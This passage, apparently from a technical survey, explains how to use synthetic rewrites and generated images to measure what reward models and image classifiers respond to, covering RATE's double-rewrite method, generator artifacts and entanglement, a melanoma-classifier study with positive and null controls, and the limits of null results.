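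The second assumption fails if a reward model gives higher scores for length only when an answer is well written. Suppose, with invented scores, that a sloppy answer gets 2 whether it is short or long, while a polished answer gets 4 if short and 5 if long. For a short, sloppy original, the true effect of length is 0. A single rewrite that makes the answer long and polished gives an estimate of 5 − 2 = 3. Comparing it with a second rewrite that is short and polished gives 5 − 4 = 1, which is the effect of length on polished answers. This estimate may be more useful if the reward model will mostly score text from language models, but it is not the effect on the original texts.

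Some attributes don't suit the method. One original response in a collection of conversations asked whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or "perfectly square". The question had no clear sentiment, but its label in the data was negative. After two rewrites, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples and used only datasets in which the attribute made sense.

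### Tests with known answers

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that started with a vowel and varied the share of misspelled words. As that share grew, both the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of these reviews with the others became more negative. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The second test treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be close to zero. The researchers selected film reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment, starting with half the reviews of each sentiment being long and ending with all the positive reviews long and all the negative ones short. As the correlation grew, the simple comparison's estimate changed greatly. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards, while RATE's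 did not.

Both tests have an expected answer of zero, so a method that could not detect real effects would also pass them. A third test partly addresses this problem. It measured how helpfulness affected the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM, while the researchers varied how often helpful responses were also complex. The effect should be positive and constant. The simple comparison's estimate rose as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, while the two rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with RATE's the steadier of the two. The true size of the effect was unknown, so the test shows that RATE's estimate is stable, but not that it is accurate. A reward model built to add a fixed bonus for some attribute would have allowed a direct test of accuracy.

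### How much do reward models care about length?

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models of the time. Simply comparing long and short responses gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. Similar comparisons for other attributes overstated the effects of complexity and helpfulness and understated that of sentiment. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly a product of how it was measured. Long answers in real data tend to differ from short ones in other ways that might raise a reward model's score.

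The company NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several suspected faults in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to RATE, the improvement was smaller than the simple comparison suggested, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

The second rewrite accounts for some of the correction. Reber and colleagues print ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from an online question forum. One answer, a hastily typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. The longer rewrite scored 0.174, and shortening that rewrite gave 0.163. The apparent benefit of length is 0.040 with one rewrite and 0.010 with two. Averaged over the eight answers, it is 0.019 with one and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but the longer version scored higher in all eight single-rewrite comparisons and in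 only five of the eight double-rewrite comparisons.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrite to test four reward models and three language models acting as judges, and asked people to choose between the same pairs of responses. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time. People also liked structure, and the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that varied jargon or vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues always started from the plainer response, so any drift between the first and second rewrites would push all their results for a given feature in the same direction.

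Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. They checked how often five reward models scored each version above an incorrect answer. An older model did better with the wordy answers, but several newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. The developers of the newer models had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

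This experiment used only one rewrite, so the rewriter's style may have caused part of the drop. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues also found that reward models score text higher or lower when it resembles the style of particular language models. Shortening the wordy answers again and scoring the result would help separate the effect of wordiness from that of the rewriter's style.

For some attributes, a tester doesn't need a rewriter. Fein and colleagues put a fixed phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that may sway reward models. A short program can add or remove these without changing any words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy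 (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that one leading reward model often favoured redundant spacing, which a language model might remove while changing something else.

### Adding in one text, removing in another

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, object that methods like RATE need someone to choose the attributes first and need new rewrites for every example. They trained a language model, the explainer, to read two responses and name the behaviours that made a reward model prefer one. To check a suggestion, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. In one set-up, training the explainer on the results of such checks raised the share of suggestions that passed both from 32% to 48%.

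Requiring both changes rules out a rewriter that improves every text, because the score would then rise after the removal too. It doesn't rule out a rewriter that makes all texts more alike. Any rewrite may raise the score of a clumsy response and lower the score of an unusually good one, so an irrelevant behaviour could pass both checks. RATE is less exposed to this problem because it compares two texts that have both been rewritten.

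The same double edit would make sense for images. In Cooke and colleagues' test, one could add a lung mass to an X-ray, remove it again and compare the two edited versions, which would cancel any trace that both edits leave. This wouldn't solve the problem of the enlarged hearts if removing the mass also shrank the heart again.

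## How can one tell whether the model or the generator caused the response?

A generator may change more than the intended attribute. Readers can see when a text rewriter has also fixed typos, but image generators also make changes that nobody can see, and the model under test may respond to those. A tester therefore has to find out what else the generator changed before attributing a changed output to the intended attribute.

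### How generated images mislead

*Reconstruction loss* is the fine detail that many editors lose when they compress and rebuild an image, before making any edit. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) passed chest X-rays through an autoencoder without editing them, then ran three disease classifiers on the reconstructions. On average, the predicted probability of disease fell by 0.12 for X-rays labelled as showing the disease and by 0.04 for the others. For X-rays with fluid around the lung, one classifier's average prediction fell from 0.54 to 0.32. If an editor then tried to remove the fluid and the average prediction was 0.30, the effect would seem to be −0.24 compared with the original X-rays, but only −0.02 compared with the unedited reconstructions would be due to the edit itself.

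A generator may reconstruct images less accurately when it was trained on another hospital's images. Xing and colleagues trained a generator on one collection of X-rays and adapted it to another. When they left its autoencoder unchanged, it distorted the area around the lungs even if they asked for no edit. Adapting the autoencoder as well roughly halved the reconstruction error.

*Colour drift* is a shift in a picture's overall colour or brightness. In a diffusion model, it can come from the starting noise. During training, even the noisiest version of a picture may keep a faint trace of the original, and the average colour survives best because the noise largely cancels out over many pixels. The model therefore learns to take the overall colour from that average. Generation starts from pure noise, which always averages near the same middle value, so the finished pictures tend towards medium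 brightness. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes this fault in Stable Diffusion.

Entanglement can create an effect or hide one. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), making a face more male also removed its makeup, because being male and wearing no makeup were correlated in the training photographs. When an edit went against such a correlation, such as adding facial hair to a woman, the method tended to leave the face unchanged. A tester who didn't look at the pictures could conclude that the classifier ignores facial hair on women.

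Strengthening an edit can make entanglement worse. If a diffusion editor's description covers several attributes, exaggerating its influence strengthens all of them, including those that should stay the same. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, call this *attribute amplification*. They reduce it by dividing the attributes into groups and giving each group its own weight:

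ε̂ = ε_empty + Σ w_m(ε_m − ε_empty),

where ε_m is the noise predicted from group m alone and w_m is its weight. The tester can use a high weight for the attribute that should change and low weights for the rest. This only works for attributes that someone has labelled.

Invisible traces come mostly from the autoencoder that turns a generator's output into pixels. *Déjà VAE* (2026) explains that passing a generated image through the same autoencoder again hardly changes it, while a real photograph changes more, although this difference did not show up in a collection of images from the web. Even a local edit can leave traces throughout the image. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) calculates that one position in the compressed image can influence a region 536 pixels wide, and *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) attributes 97% of the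 shift in unedited background to the autoencoder.

Some models seem to respond to such traces. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that text-based image search systems rank generated images above real ones with very similar content. *Generative Ghost* (2025) found the same preference for generated videos.

*Off-manifold inputs* often result from edits that are too large. When Bender and colleagues used a fixed step size in DiDAE, small steps barely changed the picture and large ones made it unrealistic.

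### How entanglement creates a false effect

Suppose a classifier ignores attribute A, but its score rises by 20 percentage points when attribute B is present. An editor adds A to 1,000 images and accidentally adds B to 400 of them. The average change is

0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 20 = 8 points,

so A appears to have an effect of 8 points. Testing more images would only make this wrong answer more precise.

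The error can also hide a real effect. If A raises the score by 8 points and the editor removes B from 40% of the images, the two changes cancel and A appears to have no effect.

A separate model that detects B can help. In the original example, the average change across the 600 images without B is zero, which is the correct answer for A. But if the detector misses B in a quarter of the images that contain it, 100 of them are counted as lacking B, and A appears to have an effect of 100 × 20/700, or about 2.9 points. The tester also has to know to look for B, as Cooke and colleagues' readers did when they recorded the enlarged hearts that RoentMod added unprompted.

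### The melanoma study

DeGrave and colleagues found that darker pigmentation was the most common difference between the "benign" and "malignant" versions of skin pictures. Rahman and colleagues asked how far to trust this kind of result, and tested their method on classifiers for which they knew the right answer.

The researchers' diffusion model generates 128-by-128-pixel skin images from noise and seven numbers, each representing one sign on a checklist dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. To test a sign, they raised its number from 0 to 1 and kept the other six numbers, the starting noise and the target colour fixed. They used one model to label the generator's training images and another, trained separately on experts' labels, to measure which signs appeared in the generated images.

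Between 78.5% and 84.8% of the first generated images had colours outside the range that contains 99% of real images. The cause was the starting noise, whose average red, green and blue values explained 90% of the variation in the finished images' average colour. The researchers therefore drew a target colour from real images, calculated which noise averages would produce it, and adjusted the noise to match. This reduced the share of outliers to between 6.6% and 13.3%. The correction mattered because changing the target colour alone shifted the melanoma classifiers' log-odds by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

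Next, they measured the off-target changes. Raising the number for pigmentation increased the measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but the blue-whitish veil, a hazy film over the lesion, by 7.2. A standard deviation here is the normal spread of a measurement across real images. Strong veils are rare, so a modest change in the veil may look large in these units. For four of the seven signs, raising the sign's own number increased that sign more than raising any other number did. The researchers concentrated on these four: pigmentation, pigment network (a mesh of pigment lines), blood vessels, and signs of regression (areas where part of a lesion has faded).

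### When the positive controls were wrong

Before the first full test, Rahman and colleagues wrote down a rule for judging whether their method worked. They trained one positive control to detect pigmentation and another to detect the veil. The sign each control was trained to detect had to produce the largest significant increase in its output for at least three of four sets of starting values. A null classifier, trained on shuffled melanoma labels, had to respond much less than the melanoma classifiers.

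The pigmentation control passed on all four sets, but the veil control failed on all four, so the method was invalid by its own rule.

The control was itself confounded. The researchers had trained it to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil labels from the quarter with the lowest, but only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil label of at least 0.5. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label and by more than 1.1 in blood vessels and pigment network, so the control had probably learned those other signs. A rival method, TCAV, passed the same test, but only because its example images were chosen using the same confounded labels.

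The researchers then built matched controls. For each of the four signs, they paired images that had a high value for that sign with images that had a low one, where both were similar in the other six signs and had the same melanoma diagnosis. They trained four classifiers per sign on these pairs. The method identified the right sign for all 16 classifiers, compared with 11 for TCAV.

Those labels came from the model that had also labelled the generator's training data, so an error in that model could have made the generator and the controls agree. The researchers therefore repeated the test with labels from the measuring model, and the method found the right sign in all 12 controls. They couldn't test the fourth sign, regression, because it had only 37 suitable pairs and they had set a minimum of 50. The second test is not fully independent either, because both models learned from the same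 expert-labelled images. The four controls for each sign also share their training pairs, so the results count as four successes in the first test and three in the second, rather than 28 separate successes.

Positive controls show that the method can find a sign when a classifier was trained to detect it. But a response to the pigmentation setting may not come from pigmentation, since a classifier that used only the veil could also respond to that setting.

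### What eighteen null classifiers revealed

One established check is to train the model on shuffled labels and see whether the explanation changes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which traces the check to work by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, an explanation that stays the same doesn't reflect what the model has learned. The paper describes the check as necessary but not sufficient.

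The outputs of the single null classifier in the first test hardly varied on any images, so its small responses were less reassuring than they looked. Its largest response was 0.091 in log-odds, only 2% of the typical largest response of a melanoma classifier. After the researchers divided each classifier's responses by the spread of its outputs on real images, this percentage rose to 47%.

They trained 17 more classifiers on meaningless labels, for a total of 18. Even so, 13% of the classifiers' results were positive and statistically significant. The ranking rule for positive controls would have accepted four of the classifiers as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

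This happens because the p-value tests whether one classifier's average response differs from zero. Almost any network that takes an image as input will respond slightly to a darker lesion. Suppose a null classifier's output rises by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between images. With 64 images, the test statistic is

0.05/(0.2/√64) = 2,

which is borderline significant. With 640 images it is about 6.3, which is overwhelming, even though the classifier knows nothing about melanoma.

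Rahman and colleagues therefore calculated a standardised margin for each control:

margin = (effect of the intended sign − largest effect of any other sign) / spread of the outputs on real images.

Dividing by the spread makes classifiers with large and small outputs comparable. Subtracting the next-largest effect removes a general tendency to respond to any change. The null classifiers then show how large a margin can arise when there is no shortcut to find. Using more images per classifier would not make a small margin large. This test is stronger than a p-value over images because the conclusion is about separately trained classifiers, and the test compares them directly.

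| Sign | Matched controls passed, first labels | Matched controls passed, second labels | Controls with a larger margin than every null classifier | Average effect on six melanoma classifiers (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 | +2.77 |
| Pigment network | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | +0.05 |
| Blood vessels | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | +0.29 |
| Regression | 4 of 4 | Too few images | Margins near zero | +2.17 |

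The regression controls had passed the ranking rule, but their near-zero margins show that another sign had almost as much effect.

### Which findings survived?

For the melanoma classifiers, the researchers divided each effect by the spread of the outputs and compared it with the null classifiers, without subtracting the next-largest effect. The pigmentation effect averaged 1.01, while the null classifiers' effects averaged 0.23 and had a 95th percentile of 0.88. With only 18 null classifiers, even a result above all of them would have a p-value of 1/19, or about 0.053.

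The pigmentation finding also held in more classifiers. The setting raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 images, by an average of 3.12 in log-odds, enough to take a probability from 5% to about 54%. It also raised the score in all 6 classifiers trained on another collection, HAM10000, by an average of 4.01. The regression effect did not transfer to the HAM10000 classifiers, where it averaged only 0.53 and was clearly positive in one of the six.

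A further analysis estimated that the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the pigmentation setting's effect, and that overall colour contributed about as much as pigmentation. In 31 sets of images where pigmentation changed more than any other sign, the melanoma score still rose in all six classifiers. The veil is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the measured changes explained at most 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses, so an unmeasured factor could still be important.

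For blood vessels, entanglement seems to have hidden a real effect. The vessel change contributed between +0.40 and +1.25 in the six classifiers, but the same setting reduced other signs, which contributed between −0.12 and −0.77, so the total was close to zero for most classifiers.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge their study's weaknesses. They set the rule for matched controls before running that test, but after the original rule had failed, and they didn't register any of the rules with an outside body. They devised the margins and the analysis of contributions after seeing results. The generator's training data included melanomas from the classifiers' test set. The test of the HAM10000 classifiers used images from the same generator, so it doesn't show whether the finding would hold with a different generator. No dermatologist judged the images.

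### How do the remedies compare?

Comparing an edited image with an unedited reconstruction, rather than with the original photograph, controls for the reconstruction loss that both share. This takes little extra work but, like LANCE's rebuilt photographs, it can't reveal damage that occurs only during an edit.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses reconstruction as one of three checks on a generator. *Composition* measures how much an image changes when no edit is requested. *Reversibility* measures how closely changing an attribute and changing it back restores the original. *Effectiveness* measures whether a separate model detects the requested change. Edits that follow the request more strongly tend to preserve less of the original image. Like RATE's double rewrites, reversibility can miss entanglement if the editor adds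 A and B together and then removes both.

Testers can address entanglement more directly by measuring the other attributes with separate models. Xing and colleagues edited X-rays to change whether there was fluid around the lung, then used separately trained models to detect the fluid and the patient's sex. With SDXL, a general text-to-image model, the fluid matched the request in 77.6% of the edited images, but the detected sex matched the original in only 68.0%. With their own adaptation of RadEdit, the fluid matched in 68.2% and the sex in 97.6%. A tester who looked only at the fluid results would therefore choose SDXL, which is the worse editor for this purpose because it causes far more unwanted change.

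The separate model has to be accurate, though. On images from another hospital, the measuring model in the melanoma study detected the veil well but was barely better than guessing at telling typical pigment networks from atypical ones (AUC 0.58). People can do this job instead. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used human ratings to check the reliability of its edited faces.

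One can also measure the model's response to harmless changes. Xing and colleagues flipped, shifted and recoloured X-rays slightly, without a generator. As they strengthened the planted shortcut in their classifiers, the classifiers' response to edits of the X-ray's direction grew, but their response to the harmless changes stayed flat. General sensitivity to altered images therefore couldn't explain the growth.

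The same comparison can overturn a finding about text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. They then repeated an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Even with this comparison, they still found clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from biographies. Equal flip rates can also hide a difference in the direction of the answer changes.

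Repeating a test with a second generator can rule out a fault specific to the first. *VIGNETTE* (2025) replaced images from the generator FLUX with images from Gemini and found similar biases in vision-language models. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that models made the same counting errors regardless of which company's model generated the pictures. But two generators can share a fault, especially one that comes from features often appearing together in web photographs.

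A second generator is also useful for testing a classifier after retraining. Xing and colleagues made training images with one version of their generator and test images with another, so that the retrained classifier couldn't do well on the test just by learning the first version's artifacts. But the two versions have the same basic design, so they may produce some of the same artifacts.

### Doing without a generator

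Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that a generator explains one black box with another. Their method changes an image from "healthy" to "diseased" without one:

1. Find the most similar image that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Find a minimal set of pixels in that image that is enough, with everything else masked, for the classifier to call it diseased.
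3. Choose a small patch in the healthy image and move its pixel values gradually towards the values in that set.
4. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, try a larger patch. Once it changes, smooth the edges.

The pixels outside the patch stay the same, apart from any smoothing at its edges, so there is no reconstruction loss or autoencoder trace. The method changed the classifier's answer for 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin images, even with tight limits on how much the image could change. A GAN and a diffusion model needed larger changes, and the GAN's results all looked alike. The method needs a varied set of diseased images to draw from.

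The patch borrows pixel values without their arrangement, so it may not look like a tumour or any other real feature. Kelly and colleagues accept this lack of realism because they want to know what the classifier will label as disease, and a change that no doctor would call disease can expose a fault. But a patch unlike anything in a real scan also makes the image off-manifold, and a classifier that responds to it may still work properly on real patients. Like a mask, a small patch also can't be used to test attributes that affect the whole image.

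Shukla avoids generators in another way, by making classifiers less biased through retraining on adversarial images. Such images are less useful for finding a shortcut, because a person can't see what changed. For an attribute as simple as colour, recolouring real photographs is easier, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

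## What can a synthetic test fail to find?

Suppose a hospital gets most of its melanoma pictures from one clinic, which saves them at a lower JPEG quality than other clinics do. JPEG compresses photographs by discarding fine detail. A classifier trained on these pictures could learn to treat heavy compression as a sign of melanoma.

A synthetic test could miss this invented shortcut at four stages. The testers may not think to test compression, the generator may be unable to change it, or a quality filter may discard the edited pictures. Even if the test changes the compression and the classifier's score moves, the person comparing the two pictures may see no difference.

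Losses compound across stages, so if each of the four stages kept 80% of the shortcuts that reached it, the whole test would find 41% of all shortcuts (0.8⁴). Positive controls often check only the later stages. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, planted preferences only for attributes already on their pipeline's list.

### Nobody proposes the attribute

A fixed list, such as race, gender and age, makes studies easy to compare, but it omits anything peculiar to one dataset.

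Captions can suggest attributes that aren't on such a list. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study models that rank images by how well they fit a query. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptors from the captions. The method then compares how often each one appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. When a model called AIMv2 ranked images for the query "person", smiling was 12 percentage points more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection.

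Captioning models make mistakes, so suppose one mentions an attribute in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't. On average,

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

Parent and colleagues use this formula to prove that an imperfect captioner still gets the direction of a difference right, as long as α is larger than β. But the observed difference can be much smaller than the true one. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.05, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 5, the smallest that the researchers usually plot. If the captioner never mentions compression, α and β are both zero, and so is the observed difference. The method also limits descriptors to two words and tests each one separately, so it can overlook combinations of attributes.

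Language models can suggest attributes that no caption mentions, but they tend to suggest plausible ones. Arcuschin and colleagues showed their model only 30 inputs per task, and an attribute present in 1% of inputs has about a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 30. Li and colleagues gave their agent, SAIA, access to the classifier's scores and its highest-scoring images. This helps, but SAIA's conclusions were less accurate for planted links that ran against stereotype, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's own expectations are the likely reason.

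Searching a generator's latent space doesn't depend on verbal descriptions, so it can find textures or exposure settings, as StylEx did with dark X-rays. But it can find only features that the generator reproduces. StylEx also ranks coordinates by their separate effects, so it may miss two that matter only in combination. *ConceptScope* (2025) needs neither captions nor a fixed list because it takes its candidates from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation of an image into many features, only a few of which are active at once. But it looks for biases in the training data, and a separate test is needed to show whether a particular classifier uses them.

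### Traces of the camera and the file

The JPEG example is realistic. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to use. They trained simple linear classifiers to predict from those numbers how a picture had been processed. With some encoders, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate at distinguishing six levels of JPEG compression. They did as well on three levels of sharpening and three of resizing.

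Encoders trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, retained the most information of this kind. Ramos and colleagues also covered 95% of each photograph to hide its content, then tried to identify the camera's manufacturer from nine options. Every CLIP-type encoder allowed more than 20% accuracy, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

These traces can affect what a system recognises. In another test, the researchers labelled each picture by finding the most similar training pictures. For some encoders, accuracy changed considerably when compression varied with the class, for example when only pictures of the wrong classes shared the test picture's compression level. But accuracy usually fell only slightly when all the training pictures had one level and the test picture had another. Robustness tests usually use this second arrangement, so a small drop there doesn't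 show that an encoder is unaffected by compression.

### The generator cannot make the change

Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, measured what four text-to-image models draw when a prompt leaves most details open, such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria". They generated 160,000 images of ten kinds of object in 16 countries and had a vision-language model answer questions about them. (Its answers matched people's 86% of the time in a check, so the figures are approximate.)

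A tester who changes only the country in a prompt also changes the road and the apparent wealth in the picture. Among generated pictures of cars, 77% of those for Nigeria showed dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those for the United States showed paved roads. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone. On a scale of apparent wealth from 1 to 5, pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

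To measure variety, Basu and colleagues used the score

(e^H − 1)/(K − 1),

where K is the number of possible answers to a question and H is the entropy of the answers. The score is 0 if every image gives the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. Two answers that split 85 to 15 score 0.53. For the appearance of the objects, the generated images averaged 0.44, while GeoDE, a collection of real photographs from many countries, scored 0.60. Newer generators were no better: Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.51 and version 3.5 scored 0.40. All four generators date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

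Checking whether generated images look real would not reveal that they lack variety. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) measured realism and coverage separately for an early version of Stable Diffusion and found that its images were generally realistic but left out much of the variety in real photographs.

A generator may still be able to draw what it leaves out by default. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) found that text-to-image models associate local place names with distinct landscapes, even though they produce narrow stereotypes at the national level. The four generators in Basu and colleagues' study consistently drew chairs with backrests, but the prompts asked only for "a chair", and most people would call a seat without a back a stool. To find out whether a generator can draw something, such as a paved road in Nigeria, a tester has to ask for it explicitly and check the result.

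Some tests fail because the generator cannot make the images they need, as with the standard GAN that could draw only healthy retinas. The JPEG shortcut would probably be another such case. Many generators redraw the whole picture, which can erase the clinic's compression traces. Comparing two generated pictures prevents false findings, but here it would hide the classifier's dependence on compression traces, because both pictures have the same traces from the generator. An ordinary program could save the real photograph at two quality settings in seconds, but the tester would first have to think of compression.

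### The generator has learned the same shortcut

*Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 170,000 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR archive, then edited X-rays with LANCE's method, by changing the text description. Asking for an X-ray without an enlarged heart also removed the pacemaker but left other devices in place. The training labels mentioned only "support devices" in general, so the generator had learned a more specific link than the labels contained. Changing a patient's age also affected the fluid around the lung, although nobody had specified a link between the two.

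Kumar and colleagues see this as a way to discover relationships in a dataset that its labels don't record. The link with pacemakers is medically plausible because patients with enlarged hearts may need one, and a pacemaker can itself contribute to the enlargement. But people also get pacemakers for conditions that don't show on an X-ray, so an edit that shrinks the heart shouldn't also remove the pacemaker. The researchers warn that such edits may reflect spurious correlations rather than causes. They show example images of the pacemaker result but don't report how often it happened.

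An editor like this can hide a shortcut completely. Imagine a classifier that ignores the heart and gives a 90% probability of enlargement when it detects a pacemaker and 20% when it doesn't. A tester takes 100 X-rays that show both and asks the editor for normal hearts. If the editor also removes 95 of the pacemakers, the average prediction falls to

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 90% = 23.5%.

The classifier appears to respond correctly to the smaller heart. If the editor had kept every pacemaker, the prediction would have stayed at 90% and the shortcut would have been obvious.

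This is likely to happen when the generator and the classifier were trained on the same archive, because both can learn the same correlation. An automatic check of the edits may not help. Kumar and colleagues measured an edit's success by how much it changed a separate classifier's output. If that classifier also relied on pacemakers, removing one would make the edit look more successful.

Rasal and colleagues had a similar problem with faces, where changing a person's smile sometimes removed their hair or glasses. They reduced it by giving the generator four more labels (male, bald, wearing lipstick and wearing a hat) and holding them fixed. That works when someone has already labelled the correlated attribute, but a hidden shortcut usually has no label.

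### A filter discards the edit

Filters can remove attributes before anyone tests them. For *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o derived 12,848 candidate attributes from photograph captions. A filter for social relevance then removed 70% of them, leaving 3,857. The filter makes sense in a study of social bias, but it would probably also discard a copyright tag.

Other filters remove attributes that the generator changes badly. Arcuschin and colleagues' check discarded 42% of the proposed attributes, including school prestige and age, so their results don't show whether either one influenced the models. For the JPEG shortcut, a filter that requires a visible difference would reject a valid pair of images as a failed edit.

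Discarding bad edits is better than keeping them, because they can create false effects. But a discarded attribute remains untested, and testers should list it as such. The list also shows where a different generator or a few manual edits would be most useful.

### Nobody can name the change

A search can find a change that moves the classifier's score, but the tester may not notice the change and so can't report it. Compression traces can be invisible, and people often miss even visible changes. Singla and colleagues' crowd workers, for example, usually didn't notice when gender changed along with a smile.

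A program can help by comparing the average colour, sharpness and compression of the two pictures, which can reveal differences that nobody can see. The tester still has to choose what to measure, so this stage can also miss an attribute that nobody thought of.

### What "no effect found" means

A null result applies only to the attributes the tester changed, the range of those changes, and the generator used. Making a picture 10% darker and finding no effect doesn't rule out an effect at 40%. Even within the tested range, a small test may miss a real effect.

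For paired yes-or-no decisions, the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect is approximately

(z₁ + z₂) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of pairs in which the decision flips. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold (1.96 for p < 0.05 and 3.29 for p < 0.001), and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. Arcuschin and colleagues give these values, in percentage points, for tests in which 20% of decisions flip:

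| Pairs | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 800 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many pairs. Failed edits also weaken the test by shrinking the measured effect. If 30% of the edits change nothing, a true effect of 6.6 points appears as 4.6 points.

No synthetic test can support a claim as broad as "We found no bias." An auditor should therefore report which attributes they tried and over what range, which ones they dropped and why, how often the edits succeeded, and the smallest effect they could have detected. For example, an auditor might write, "We changed the applicant's first name in 1,600 applications. The edit succeeded in 95% of them, and we had an 80% chance of detecting a net effect of 5 points."

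Suppose 20 of 800 decisions flip one way and 16 flip the other. The net effect is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.0 to 2.0, so a net effect of 5 points is very unlikely. The auditor should still report that 36 decisions changed.

Published results can fail to distinguish a null result from a missing test. In Arcuschin and colleagues' results tables, "n.s." marks both attributes that they tested without a significant result and attributes that the language model never proposed for the model under test. Someone deciding whether to use one of these models would need to know which of the two applies.

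### Don't real test sets have gaps too?

Real test sets also have gaps, often larger than those in synthetic ones, which is why RadEdit's generated X-rays of chest drains without a collapsed lung were useful. Real photographs can also lack variety. GeoDE's photographs varied in apparent wealth only about as much as the generated images did, although they did better on the appearance of objects and backgrounds.

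Incomplete synthetic tests can still be useful, but they may miss the same cases as the real test set. A combination of features that is rare in web photographs will also be rare in a test set drawn from the web, and a generator trained on such photographs may draw it badly. Passing both tests is then weaker evidence that a model has no hidden shortcuts than passing two independent tests would be.

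Using several generators helps with faults that are specific to one of them. But generators don't fail at random, so two that each fail on 30% of attributes can both fail on more than the 9% expected by chance. In Basu and colleagues' study, all four generators left out chairs without backrests, so adding a second or third would not have helped. A different kind of tool is more likely to fill the gap, such as a renderer for unusual objects or a short program for compression.

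The same applies to proposals. Parent and colleagues suggest pooling the output of several captioning models, which should make the list more stable, but if compression is missing from every model's output, it will be missing from the pooled list too. People who know how a dataset was made can add what the models leave out. Lang and colleagues' panel, for example, traced an odd result to a screening programme's referral rules. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline also accepts attributes proposed by people.

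Testing more attributes reduces statistical power only slightly. Going from 84 attributes to 168 halves the Bonferroni threshold but raises the smallest detectable effect by only about 4%. An auditor can also check whether the camera model, file size or compression setting predicts the label in the training data. This check needs no generator and would have exposed the clinic's JPEG settings.
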